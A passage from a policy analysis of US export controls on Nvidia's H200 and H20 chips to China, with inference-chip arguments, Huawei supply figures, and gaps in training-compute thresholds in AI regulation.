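The Bureau says the conditions are meant to keep China from overtaking the United States in computing capability or supply, and that the change protects "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, also gave a commercial reason. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, he said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology, and that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Members of Congress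 were less confident. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely.

McGuire's main objection is that the rule is incoherent, because it describes sales to China as a serious risk and then creates a way to make them. He thinks the conditions would block most or all exports if officials applied them strictly, and would achieve nothing if officials applied them loosely.

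McGuire doubts that a seller could honestly make some of the certifications. High-bandwidth memory is scarce worldwide and manufacturers cannot quickly make more, so any H200 made for China uses memory that could have gone into a chip for an American customer. The seller must also certify that the buyer will keep the military from using the chips, yet the likely buyers include Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. McGuire also argues that the Commerce Department would struggle to prove any of these certifications false. In the rule, the Bureau promises to check them routinely by whatever methods it thinks fit, but it does not explain how it would check who is using a server in Shenzhen. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, similarly called the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable.

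The volume limit is easier to check, since a manufacturer knows what it has sold, but it is generous. Estimates differ slightly:

| Source | H200s the limit would allow | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | About 1 million | 250% more computing power installed in China in 2026 than domestic chips alone would provide |
| CNAS | Almost 900,000, in H200 equivalents | More than twice the expected output of Chinese factories that year |
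| IAPS | About 890,000 | More than 250% above the projected 2026 baseline, and more again for inference |

The IAPS figures come from *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, which also considers inference because of the H200's memory. In the standard case, 890,000 H200s would perform 2.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, enough for 24 training runs at 10^26 operations each. McGuire thinks the limit could also allow a similar number of H100s.

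He also worries about the precedent. He calculates that if the government applied the same 50% formula to Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year later, China could buy 2.5 million of them and add over ten times as much computing power as its own chips would supply. The government has not decided to do this, and the current limits exclude Blackwell.

McGuire says the rule allows chips 13 times as powerful as before. This matches the ratio of the new 21,000 limit to the 1,600 threshold, below which a data-centre chip needed no licence at any density. The increase is smaller when measured against the H20, the best chip Nvidia had been selling in China. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's rating but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so the rule gave Chinese companies far more capability for training but not much more, per chip, for generating text.

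### How many H200s reached China

The Bureau was slow to license H200 exports. In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence for a small number of the chips but no revenue from it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. Production restarted in March. By May the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had still delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

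In November, Mast's committee published the licensing data. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reported that the department approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, out of 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell. Officials therefore refused or held back about three-quarters of the chips requested, which suggests they were not approving applications automatically. But Tencent received permission for all 150,000 chips it had requested, although it had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reported that Alibaba got 75,000 of about 950,000. Tencent's total is twice the reported limit per company, perhaps because it includes AMD chips, since the documents do not separate the two makers.

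The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

Far fewer chips arrived than the department approved, mainly because the Chinese government, which wanted companies to use domestic processors, held them back. Chinese officials also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s, since the chips had to pass through the United States on the way, according to Engadget. In January China had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a total of more than 400,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, but buyers later pulled back after guidance from the government.

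On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent through case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

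By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. In the standard case, 10,000 H200s perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is above the EU threshold and about a quarter of the American states' threshold. The 600,000 in Hong Kong could perform 1.6 × 10^27 operations in the same time. CNA also cites a July report that Chinese officials would approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

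Nobody has published an official number of chips delivered, but Nvidia's revenue allows a rough estimate. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and much less in the quarter before. An eight-chip H200 server in China cost roughly $300,000 in late 2025, or under $40,000 a chip, before shortages tripled the price. At the late-2025 price, the quarter's sales would be about 64,000 chips, and at half that price about 130,000. Financial Express notes that the revenue may include other products. The estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost several times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in both quarters combined, so most were probably still unsold, unless the estimate is wrong.

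On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. She gave no reason, and Nvidia left the chips out of its sales forecast.

Some chips also reach China without a licence. CNA's sources describe small quantities moving through intermediaries. A lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) said Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told two House committees under oath on 1 December that some American AI chips had ended up in China in breach of the rules. Huang had previously denied this, and the lawmaker said he did not specifically say Nvidia's chips were among them. Chinese companies could also rent H200s in other countries, but the November 2026 rule now restricts this.

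The largest buyers have turned to a weaker product that needs no licence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is about $11,700 a card, close to what an H20 cost in 2025.

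## Should chips for running models be controlled? The argument, premise by premise

In 2025 the US government blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed the sales again. The H20 has fast memory and slow arithmetic. Supporters and opponents of the sales mostly agreed about the chip itself but disagreed about the purpose of the controls and how soon Chinese companies could do without American chips.

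### The case for control

IFP made much of the case for controlling such chips. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, added an account of why inference matters, and McGuire supplied estimates of Chinese production. Together their argument has four premises:

1. Using AI throughout an economy takes a large amount of inference.
2. Inference also helps to build better models, because developers use it for reinforcement learning and to write synthetic training data.
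3. A chip with fast memory is good at inference even if its arithmetic is slow.
4. Chinese companies cannot yet make enough of these chips themselves.

Proponents conclude that the United States should control chips for running models, because selling them to China expands both the AI it can use and the AI it can develop. A government that only wanted to slow model development could reach the same conclusion without the premise about everyday use. It would still need the premise about Chinese supply, because a ban achieves little if Chinese buyers can get equally good chips at home.

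On everyday use, Somala points to reasoning models and to agents, which keep generating text as they carry out a task. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* concludes that China's "AI+" programmes, which promote AI in nearly every industry, need inference on a very large scale. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese AI chip market will be worth 646 billion yuan in 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

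Somala describes a loop in which inference improves models. A reasoning model generates good synthetic data, and developers fine-tune a base model on it. They then turn the improved base model into a stronger reasoning model, which generates better data. He expects automated research to work similarly, with more inference letting a laboratory run more AI researchers in parallel.

To support the premise about memory, he estimates that chips use only about 10% of their arithmetic speed when generating text, compared with 30–50% in training. Arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6, so the gap between them widens with each generation. Over six years, arithmetic speed grows about 27-fold and memory bandwidth about fourfold.

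IFP tests the premise about supply against the export regulations' definition of an available foreign alternative. The product must be comparable in quality, and buyers must be able to get enough of it to make the US control ineffective. In April 2025 IFP thought Huawei's Ascend 910C would not meet the quantity requirement. Huawei had obtained more than two million dies from the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC through shell companies and had stockpiled memory, but IFP expected these stocks to run out after about a million chips.

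McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice his own median estimates. Even then, he estimated, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

### The case for sale

*A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* presents the best argument Leicht could find for the sales, though he doesn't fully endorse it. In this argument, the 2022 US controls aimed only to keep China from developing frontier models. China was angry but adapted, partly because it believed it could still use AI to expand its economy. Chinese leaders would take a ban on the H20 as a sign that the United States now wanted to hold back that economy too.

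Leicht accepts that H20s can improve and customise pre-trained models. But he argues that a country that could import only H20s would not have the chips to build a competitive frontier model. He also thinks the United States is ahead and therefore has reason to avoid provoking China into drastic steps such as sabotage, a state-run AI project or faster plans to take Taiwan.

Trump administration officials put more weight on software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, which have more than four million developers worldwide, according to Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*. Switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting code for a less mature system. Rhodium Group reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales should "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". On this view, when Chinese companies keep using Nvidia, Huawei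 has fewer customers helping it improve its chips and software.

Rhodium Group calls this policy a "sliding scale": Washington would allow exports of better chips as Huawei's improve. The Biden administration kept the threshold fixed. Officials who favour the sliding scale say a fixed threshold would give China's market to Huawei as soon as Huawei's chips passed it.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that scarcity makes China invest more in its own chips. It also warns that if Huawei's data-centre chips became nearly as good as American ones, other countries where Huawei has sold large numbers of phones and other devices would have a reason to buy their chips from Huawei too. It favours letting Nvidia and AMD sell China capable chips, though not their best.

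Nvidia has also appealed to the national interest. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said on a podcast in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

### How much computing goes into inference

No side disputes that running models takes a lot of computing power. The spending figures below, which Epoch AI compiled from press reports, give an idea of how much.

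| Company and year | Developing models | Serving users | Share for serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |

OpenAI's development spending in 2024 was $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, according to Epoch AI. The research figure spreads some costs over several years. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's inference spending from the company's reported profit margin and a late-2025 revenue projection. For 2025, Epoch AI describes OpenAI's split only as roughly even.

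These figures support the premise that deployment takes a lot of inference, at least at American companies with very many users. They understate how much inference is used in building models, because reinforcement learning falls under development even though the model spends much of it generating text.

Reinforcement learning became more important from about September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute could then improve a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer that had needed to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and better post-training methods. By the estimates given earlier, reinforcement learning took up to about a quarter of the total for DeepSeek's R1.

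It is less clear that reinforcement learning will keep growing. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's benchmark data to compare improving a reasoning model through more reinforcement learning with letting the finished model use more compute on each answer (inference). Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord expects such increases in reinforcement learning to become impractical soon, so that most further gains will come from models writing longer chains of reasoning for users.

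If Ord's finding is right, reinforcement learning will not absorb an ever larger share of computing power, which weakens one part of the case for control. But a reasoning model's performance will depend increasingly on how much inference its owner can run, which strengthens another part and makes Leicht's line between developing and deploying a model harder to draw.

### Is the H20 really a poor training chip?

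A developer needs 6.7 H20s to match one H100 in pre-training. In the earlier example of a 70 GB model serving many conversations, one H20 generated as much text as 2.6 H100s, so about 0.4 of an H20 replaces an H100. A developer that does both kinds of work needs between 0.4 and 6.7 H20s per H100. The table assumes the developer has only H20s and must use them for everything.

| Share of H100 time spent generating text | H20s needed to replace one H100 |
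|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 75% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.4 |

One H20 therefore matches one H100 only when about nine-tenths of the work is generating text. The example also favours the H20, because the model almost fills the H100's memory. With the small model in the same section, the H100 is about 1.5 times as fast at generating text, and the H20 would not match it on any mix of work. So the table supports Leicht's claim that a company with only H20s would be at a serious disadvantage in building a frontier model.

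It would be able to build one. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered in 2025 could in theory perform five training runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

Chinese companies also have other chips, which they can free for training by buying H20s to run their models. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses half of them to serve its users. It buys 41,900 H20s, which have the same total memory bandwidth as those 50,000 H100s, and moves the serving to them. In the standard case, the 50,000 freed H100s can perform 1.3 × 10^26 training operations in 90 days, which is above the American states' threshold.

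Leicht calls this objection the "total compute" view. He answers that limiting all of a country's computing power limits its economy, whatever the purpose, and that China would probably treat such a policy as an attack on its growth. That may be a good reason to hesitate, but in giving it he accepts that inference chips help with training.

### What Chinese laboratories use

By September 2026 Chinese developers were dividing the work much as this example suggests. The Straits Times reports that frontier laboratories such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Chinese officials reportedly planned the same division, with the H200 reserved for training.

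Huawei has designed different chips for the two stages of inference. According to OhmyNews' Korean analysis *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, the Ascend 950PR, designed for reading prompts, has a memory bandwidth of 1,600 GB/s, while the 950DT, designed for writing answers and for training, has 4,000 GB/s. The Ascend 950 generation performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a total processing performance of 8,000.

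The 950DT has the same memory bandwidth as the H20 and more than three times the H20's rating. These are Huawei's figures. Huawei planned to release the chip in the last quarter of 2026, so there is no record yet of how it performs in use, and the earlier 910C fell short of its rating in use. Still, a Chinese company can now order a domestic chip comparable to the H20 on paper, which it could not do in April 2025.

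China's timetable has also moved up. In late 2025, McGuire expected Huawei to have no chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived at the end of 2027. Huawei has since announced the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027.

### How many chips Huawei can make

The stronger part of the supply premise is about quantity. Estimates of China's 2025 production varied widely. McGuire collected the first three below, and Rhodium Group reported the fourth.

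| Source of the estimate | AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 |
| Other projections, counting dies obtained from TSMC | 700,000 or more |

SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, but that US controls on high-bandwidth memory would leave it with enough memory to finish at most a fifth of them. Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Somala cites, and most of them probably went to China. A ban on the H20 would therefore remove more chips than Huawei was likely to add.

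The memory shortage continued through 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships its own brand of this memory but has not named the manufacturer. According to OhmyNews, the Chinese memory maker CXMT had planned to devote 20% of its capacity for ordinary working memory to high-bandwidth memory in 2026.

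Chinese chip makers increasingly buy the memory on the grey market, at several times the price that foreign companies pay. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports the effect on finished products:

- The Ascend 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 by September.
- The 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000.
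- The 950DT, which was not yet on sale, rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan.

At the exchange rate in the article, Huawei's 950DT costs about $37,000, roughly three times what an H20 cost in 2025. The 950DT does more arithmetic, but a buyer who mainly wants fast memory would pay the higher price for the same bandwidth.

These prices are good evidence that China still cannot make enough chips, whatever their quality. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would equal 40% of Huawei's total 2025 output, going by the highest figure from people familiar with its plans. Companies ordered 1.3 million H20s that year, eight times DeepSeek's number, and each H20 has the same memory bandwidth as a 950DT.

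Somala gives two reasons to expect less from a ban. First, older chips remain useful for inference, often delivering 60–70% of the performance of the current generation, and Chinese companies have large stocks of A100s, A800s and H800s. Second, Chinese companies are good at using computing power efficiently. He calculates that if China had a fifteenth of the hardware and used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run nearly twice as much inference as the United States.

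The second calculation depends on American companies failing to copy the methods. DeepSeek described its methods publicly, so any advantage is likely to be short-lived unless Chinese developers start keeping their methods secret. The point about older chips is more durable, but Somala takes it as a reason to act quickly. Inference chips stay useful for years, so any H20 sold now will still be serving users long after the government changes its policy.

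### Do bans speed up Chinese substitutes?

Supporters of the sales disagree about whether a ban would increase China's investment in its own chips. Brookings expects that it would. Leicht thinks China will expand its chip production as fast as it can regardless, so American exports will matter for only a few years. Wu also describes China's chip drive as mainly state-led and expects the H20 to have little effect on it, but thinks past sanctions sped up Chinese work on chip design and packaging.

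Events in 2026 fit Leicht's account better than Brookings'. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, Beijing kept most of them out and urged companies to buy less capable Chinese ones. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

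In late 2025, McGuire instead called China's refusal of H20s almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. China then got permission to buy better chips and still held them back, which makes that explanation less likely, though Beijing may have been hoping for Blackwell.

Rhodium Group adds that the sliding scale rewards Chinese progress. If Washington allows better exports whenever Huawei improves, supporting Huawei is also a way to get better American chips. Chinese developers also have reason to prepare for tighter rules, since Washington could reimpose them at any time.

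The software argument has more support, because Chinese companies prefer Nvidia when they can choose. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its licence-free graphics cards in 2026. But according to Rhodium Group, Huawei is working on software to run CUDA-based models on its Ascend chips, much as it kept its phone system compatible with Android while developers moved to it. Leicht argues that sales would delay the combination of Chinese hardware and software, and that this delay might matter more than the inference capacity China gains. Nobody has measured either effect, and doing so would probably be very difficult.

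Leicht's own objection to the sales is that every H20 in China frees a Huawei chip for export, which would weaken the American effort to supply the rest of the world. Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt while its customers in China face shortages, according to The Straits Times.

### Money and escalation

The argument that sales to China fund American firms was stronger before the controls. McGuire reports that Nvidia then earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. In the quarter to October 2026, its licensed sales there were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

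A company loses much less from a ban if it already has more orders than it can fill. IFP argued in 2025 that manufacturing capacity used for H20s could make H100s or better chips for American buyers. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, made a similar argument in November 2026, after the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new data-centre rule would cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of revenue the following year. She said the rule would not affect total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders for its newer chips.

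Nvidia has also largely stopped arguing for exports. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* calls the company's November decision a notable shift after years of fighting to sell more to China. The decision came within a week of the departure of Huang, who had been the loudest advocate for exports.

There is evidence that chip controls provoke retaliation, though it does not directly concern the H20. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US export controls. According to Rhodium Group, this prompted China to restrict export licences for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world. The US restricted the H20 on the same day that it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, so the effects of the two measures are hard to separate.

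Administration officials later said they had always intended the H20 restriction as a bargaining chip. Lutnick suggested that the government lifted it in return for rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. If Lutnick was right, the government was not following the careful doctrine that Leicht reconstructs. Leicht's argument could still be sound, but it would not explain what officials did.

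China's commerce ministry also promised "countermeasures" against the November 2026 rule on data centres, without giving details, The Vanguard USA reports. The rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, and allowing that use was one compromise open to someone who opposed selling the H20. Leicht had liked the idea of renting out H20s abroad, but doubted that China would let its economy depend on computers that a foreign government could switch off.

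### What each test assumes

The four chips below show how much the choice of test matters. Each figure is a percentage of the H100's.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 15% | 119% |
| Nvidia H200 | 100% | 143% |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 51% | 48% |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 51% | 119% |

The H20 is the slowest of the four chips at arithmetic, so officials who judge by arithmetic alone can reasonably allow its export. But its memory bandwidth equals that of Huawei's best chip for generating text. An arithmetic test also treats the 950PR and the 950DT as the same, although Huawei charges about three times as much for the 950DT.

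An arithmetic test suits a government that wants to slow pre-training, assuming that pre-training remains the main way to improve models and that companies cannot use inference chips to free other chips for training. Developments since late 2024 have weakened the first assumption, and the way Chinese laboratories divide their chips between training and inference is evidence against the second.

A memory bandwidth threshold suits a government that wants to limit how widely China can use AI, or to slow reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic data. But it restricts chips for a hospital's chatbot as much as chips for a laboratory's next model, so officials who adopt it cannot easily claim to be leaving ordinary commerce alone.

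Software also changes how much a chip can do with a given memory bandwidth. Shorter number formats cut the data a chip must read for each token. According to Somala, DeepSeek's compressed way of storing conversation histories reduces their size by over 90% and makes arithmetic speed the limit again for short and medium-length conversations. A bandwidth threshold therefore becomes less effective as developers find ways to read less from memory, much as a training-compute threshold does when they find more efficient ways to train.

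Adding up chips by their arithmetic performance has the opposite problem, because it can understate growth in inference capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, the kind that AI agents use, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

### Which aim officials have stated

US officials have described the aim differently over time. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote about chips that could train frontier models for military uses, and its request for finer limits concerned training large systems. In Beijing in 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States was focused on "only the most sensitive technology" and was not trying to hold China back. Both statements fit an arithmetic test and support Leicht's reading of the original policy.

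McGuire describes the goal of the 2022 controls more broadly, as hindering China's ability to "develop or run AI models at scale". That goal would justify a test on memory bandwidth. But when the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, partly for its memory, it cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. It did not say it wanted to limit everyday use of AI in China.

The November 2026 rule comes closer to controlling use. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers abroad. Holland & Knight quotes a wider purpose from the rule itself, to keep certain foreign actors from "leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" to threaten American security. That purpose covers running models as well as training them. The exemption for shopping and social media recommendations also implies that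 officials considered everyday uses and exempted some on purpose.

Yet the rule measures computing power by arithmetic alone. Its limit is set in aggregate total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It therefore takes as many H200s as H100s to reach the limit, even though the H200s' faster memory lets them generate more text.

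## What a training count misses when capability comes from elsewhere

Export rules that rate chips only by arithmetic performance leave out the benefit of fast memory, and safety laws that count training operations also miss some sources of capability. The count excludes the computation used to run a model, although many models give better answers when they compute for longer. It also doesn't measure the advantage a developer gains from starting with an existing model, training on a stronger model's outputs or using a more efficient algorithm.

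### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that extra inference could undermine training-compute thresholds. His argument has four steps:

1. Laws use a line in training compute to separate the few models that could be dangerous from the rest.
2. Many trained models do better on a task if they spend more compute on it.
3. Ten times as much inference on a task often helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training.
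4. A model trained below the line can therefore perform like one above it, and its training total does not change.

Ord turns the third step into a rule of thumb, in which every quantity is a power of ten:

effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations gets 10,000 times the usual inference, which is four powers of ten. The effective exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs like one trained with nearly 10^27 operations. By the same rule, the model would need about 27 times the usual inference to match one trained at the EU's threshold of 10^25, and about 720 times to match one at the American states' threshold of 10^26.

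DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is a clear example of the second step. It could pick a move straight from its trained network, or first use the network to search through possible continuations. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the finished program was rated 3,055 without the search and an estimated 5,185 with it. The best human players are in the low 3,000s.

Extra inference costs money every time the model is used. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. By his simplified formula, about 10 billion answers take as much compute as pre-training, so making every answer 10,000 times longer would be prohibitively expensive. But a user with one important question could have the model write 10 million tokens, a millionth of the number it trained on. Ord expects the problem to appear first as very large amounts of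 inference on a few tasks.

### Where the gains level off

Ord's main reservation is that many ways of using extra inference compute eventually stop helping, and getting past that point takes research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts helps to explain this. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, compare two methods. In one, the model answers N times and a checker picks out a correct answer if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

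1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Finding the correct attempt requires a reliable checker, such as a program that runs the model's code.

Without a checker, the model can take a majority vote among its answers. On a question with two possible answers, a vote over enough attempts is almost always right if the model is right more than half the time, and almost always wrong if it is right less than half the time. Further attempts don't change the result. Neither a checker nor voting helps with a problem the model can never solve.

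*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that, on most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute cuts the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100, after which the gains level off. In maths and coding, where a computer can often check the answer, using 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. With these increases in inference, Ord's model trained with 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26 on most tasks, and like one trained with 10^27 to 10^28 in maths and coding. These estimates fit Ord's rule but don't independently support it, because both works rely on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson.

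The point at which performance plateaus also moves. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that even o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and maths, though it would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, the vetoed California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

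Ord suggests a two-part threshold. The law would cover every model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose post-training lets it benefit from large amounts of inference compute. Regulators would need to test for the second condition, for example by running the model on the same problems with two different compute budgets. Ord dislikes the added complexity and the loss of a clear line.

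Some proposed international treaties also treat post-training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give thresholds. One of these, by Scher, would prohibit training above 10^24 operations in total and post-training above 10^23. DeepSeek's R1 would have broken both limits. The first phase of its reinforcement learning alone took about 6 × 10^23 operations, about six times the post-training limit.

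Defenders of the existing thresholds can allow for extra inference by leaving a margin. A filter only has to include most of the models that need examining, so lawmakers could lower the line by a factor of ten and keep counting training compute alone. At the end of 2024 this would have affected few organisations, because fewer than 20 had trained a model above 10^25 and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. It would be much more burdensome now, when the number of models above 10^25 is already becoming a problem.

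### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI writes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, even though it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Reinforcement learning let OpenAI use less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, which take longer on a larger model. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

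The training compute of other leading models also grew slowly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat them.

Caputo (2025) explains that while pre-training was the main source of progress, scaling laws let regulators roughly predict a new model's abilities from the size of its training run and prepare for the risks. Regulators lose this when capability comes from elsewhere. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which sets out the case for thresholds, says training compute correlates strongly with capability "for a given type of AI model". GPT-5 relied much more on reasoning methods than GPT-4.5 did, so the two are arguably different types, and the correlation may not hold between them.

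A threshold used as a filter treats two models differently only if it falls between their compute totals. Epoch AI estimates which of the two models used more compute but gives neither total in operations, so its finding does not show that GPT-5 fell below any legal threshold. The finding does count against using training compute to rank models or to set duties that grow with the total.

Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be brief. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further progress would again require larger runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year, though a long-run average could hide a dip lasting a year or two.

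### Fine-tuning, reuse and distillation

The EU and the American states now add later training to a model's total, which largely prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training to just below it and then continuing, but other ways around it remain.

A training count can miss capability that an outsider adds by fine-tuning. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the EU's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. This rule assumes that small amounts of fine-tuning change little, which is usually but not always true. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* cites a report that one method drastically improved a language model's performance on particular tasks using 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

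In model expansion, the developer trains a small model, adds untrained parameters to make it larger, and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Published experiments saved between 20% and 76% of the compute, depending on the method. The whole run still counts towards the EU total, but the resulting model is better than one trained from scratch with the same compute.

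Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs, is harder for the law to deal with. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. The paper proposes assuming that distillation reduces compute by up to tenfold, based partly on students as small as about a tenth the size of their teachers. That assumption treats the best results as typical and relies partly on model size, which is a different quantity from training compute.

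The EU's counting rules leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, so a developer could use distillation to stay below the threshold. Suppose it trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations and never sells it. The developer then uses 10^24 operations to generate training text with the teacher and 5 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on that text. The smaller model's official total is 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, although its abilities come from a training run above it.

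Sources disagree on whether the EU would regulate the unsold model. Ord says the Act's threshold requires oversight only when a company deploys the model in the EU. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Pistillo that finds the Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to AI systems a company uses internally, but adds that nobody has worked out what the resulting duties mean in practice.

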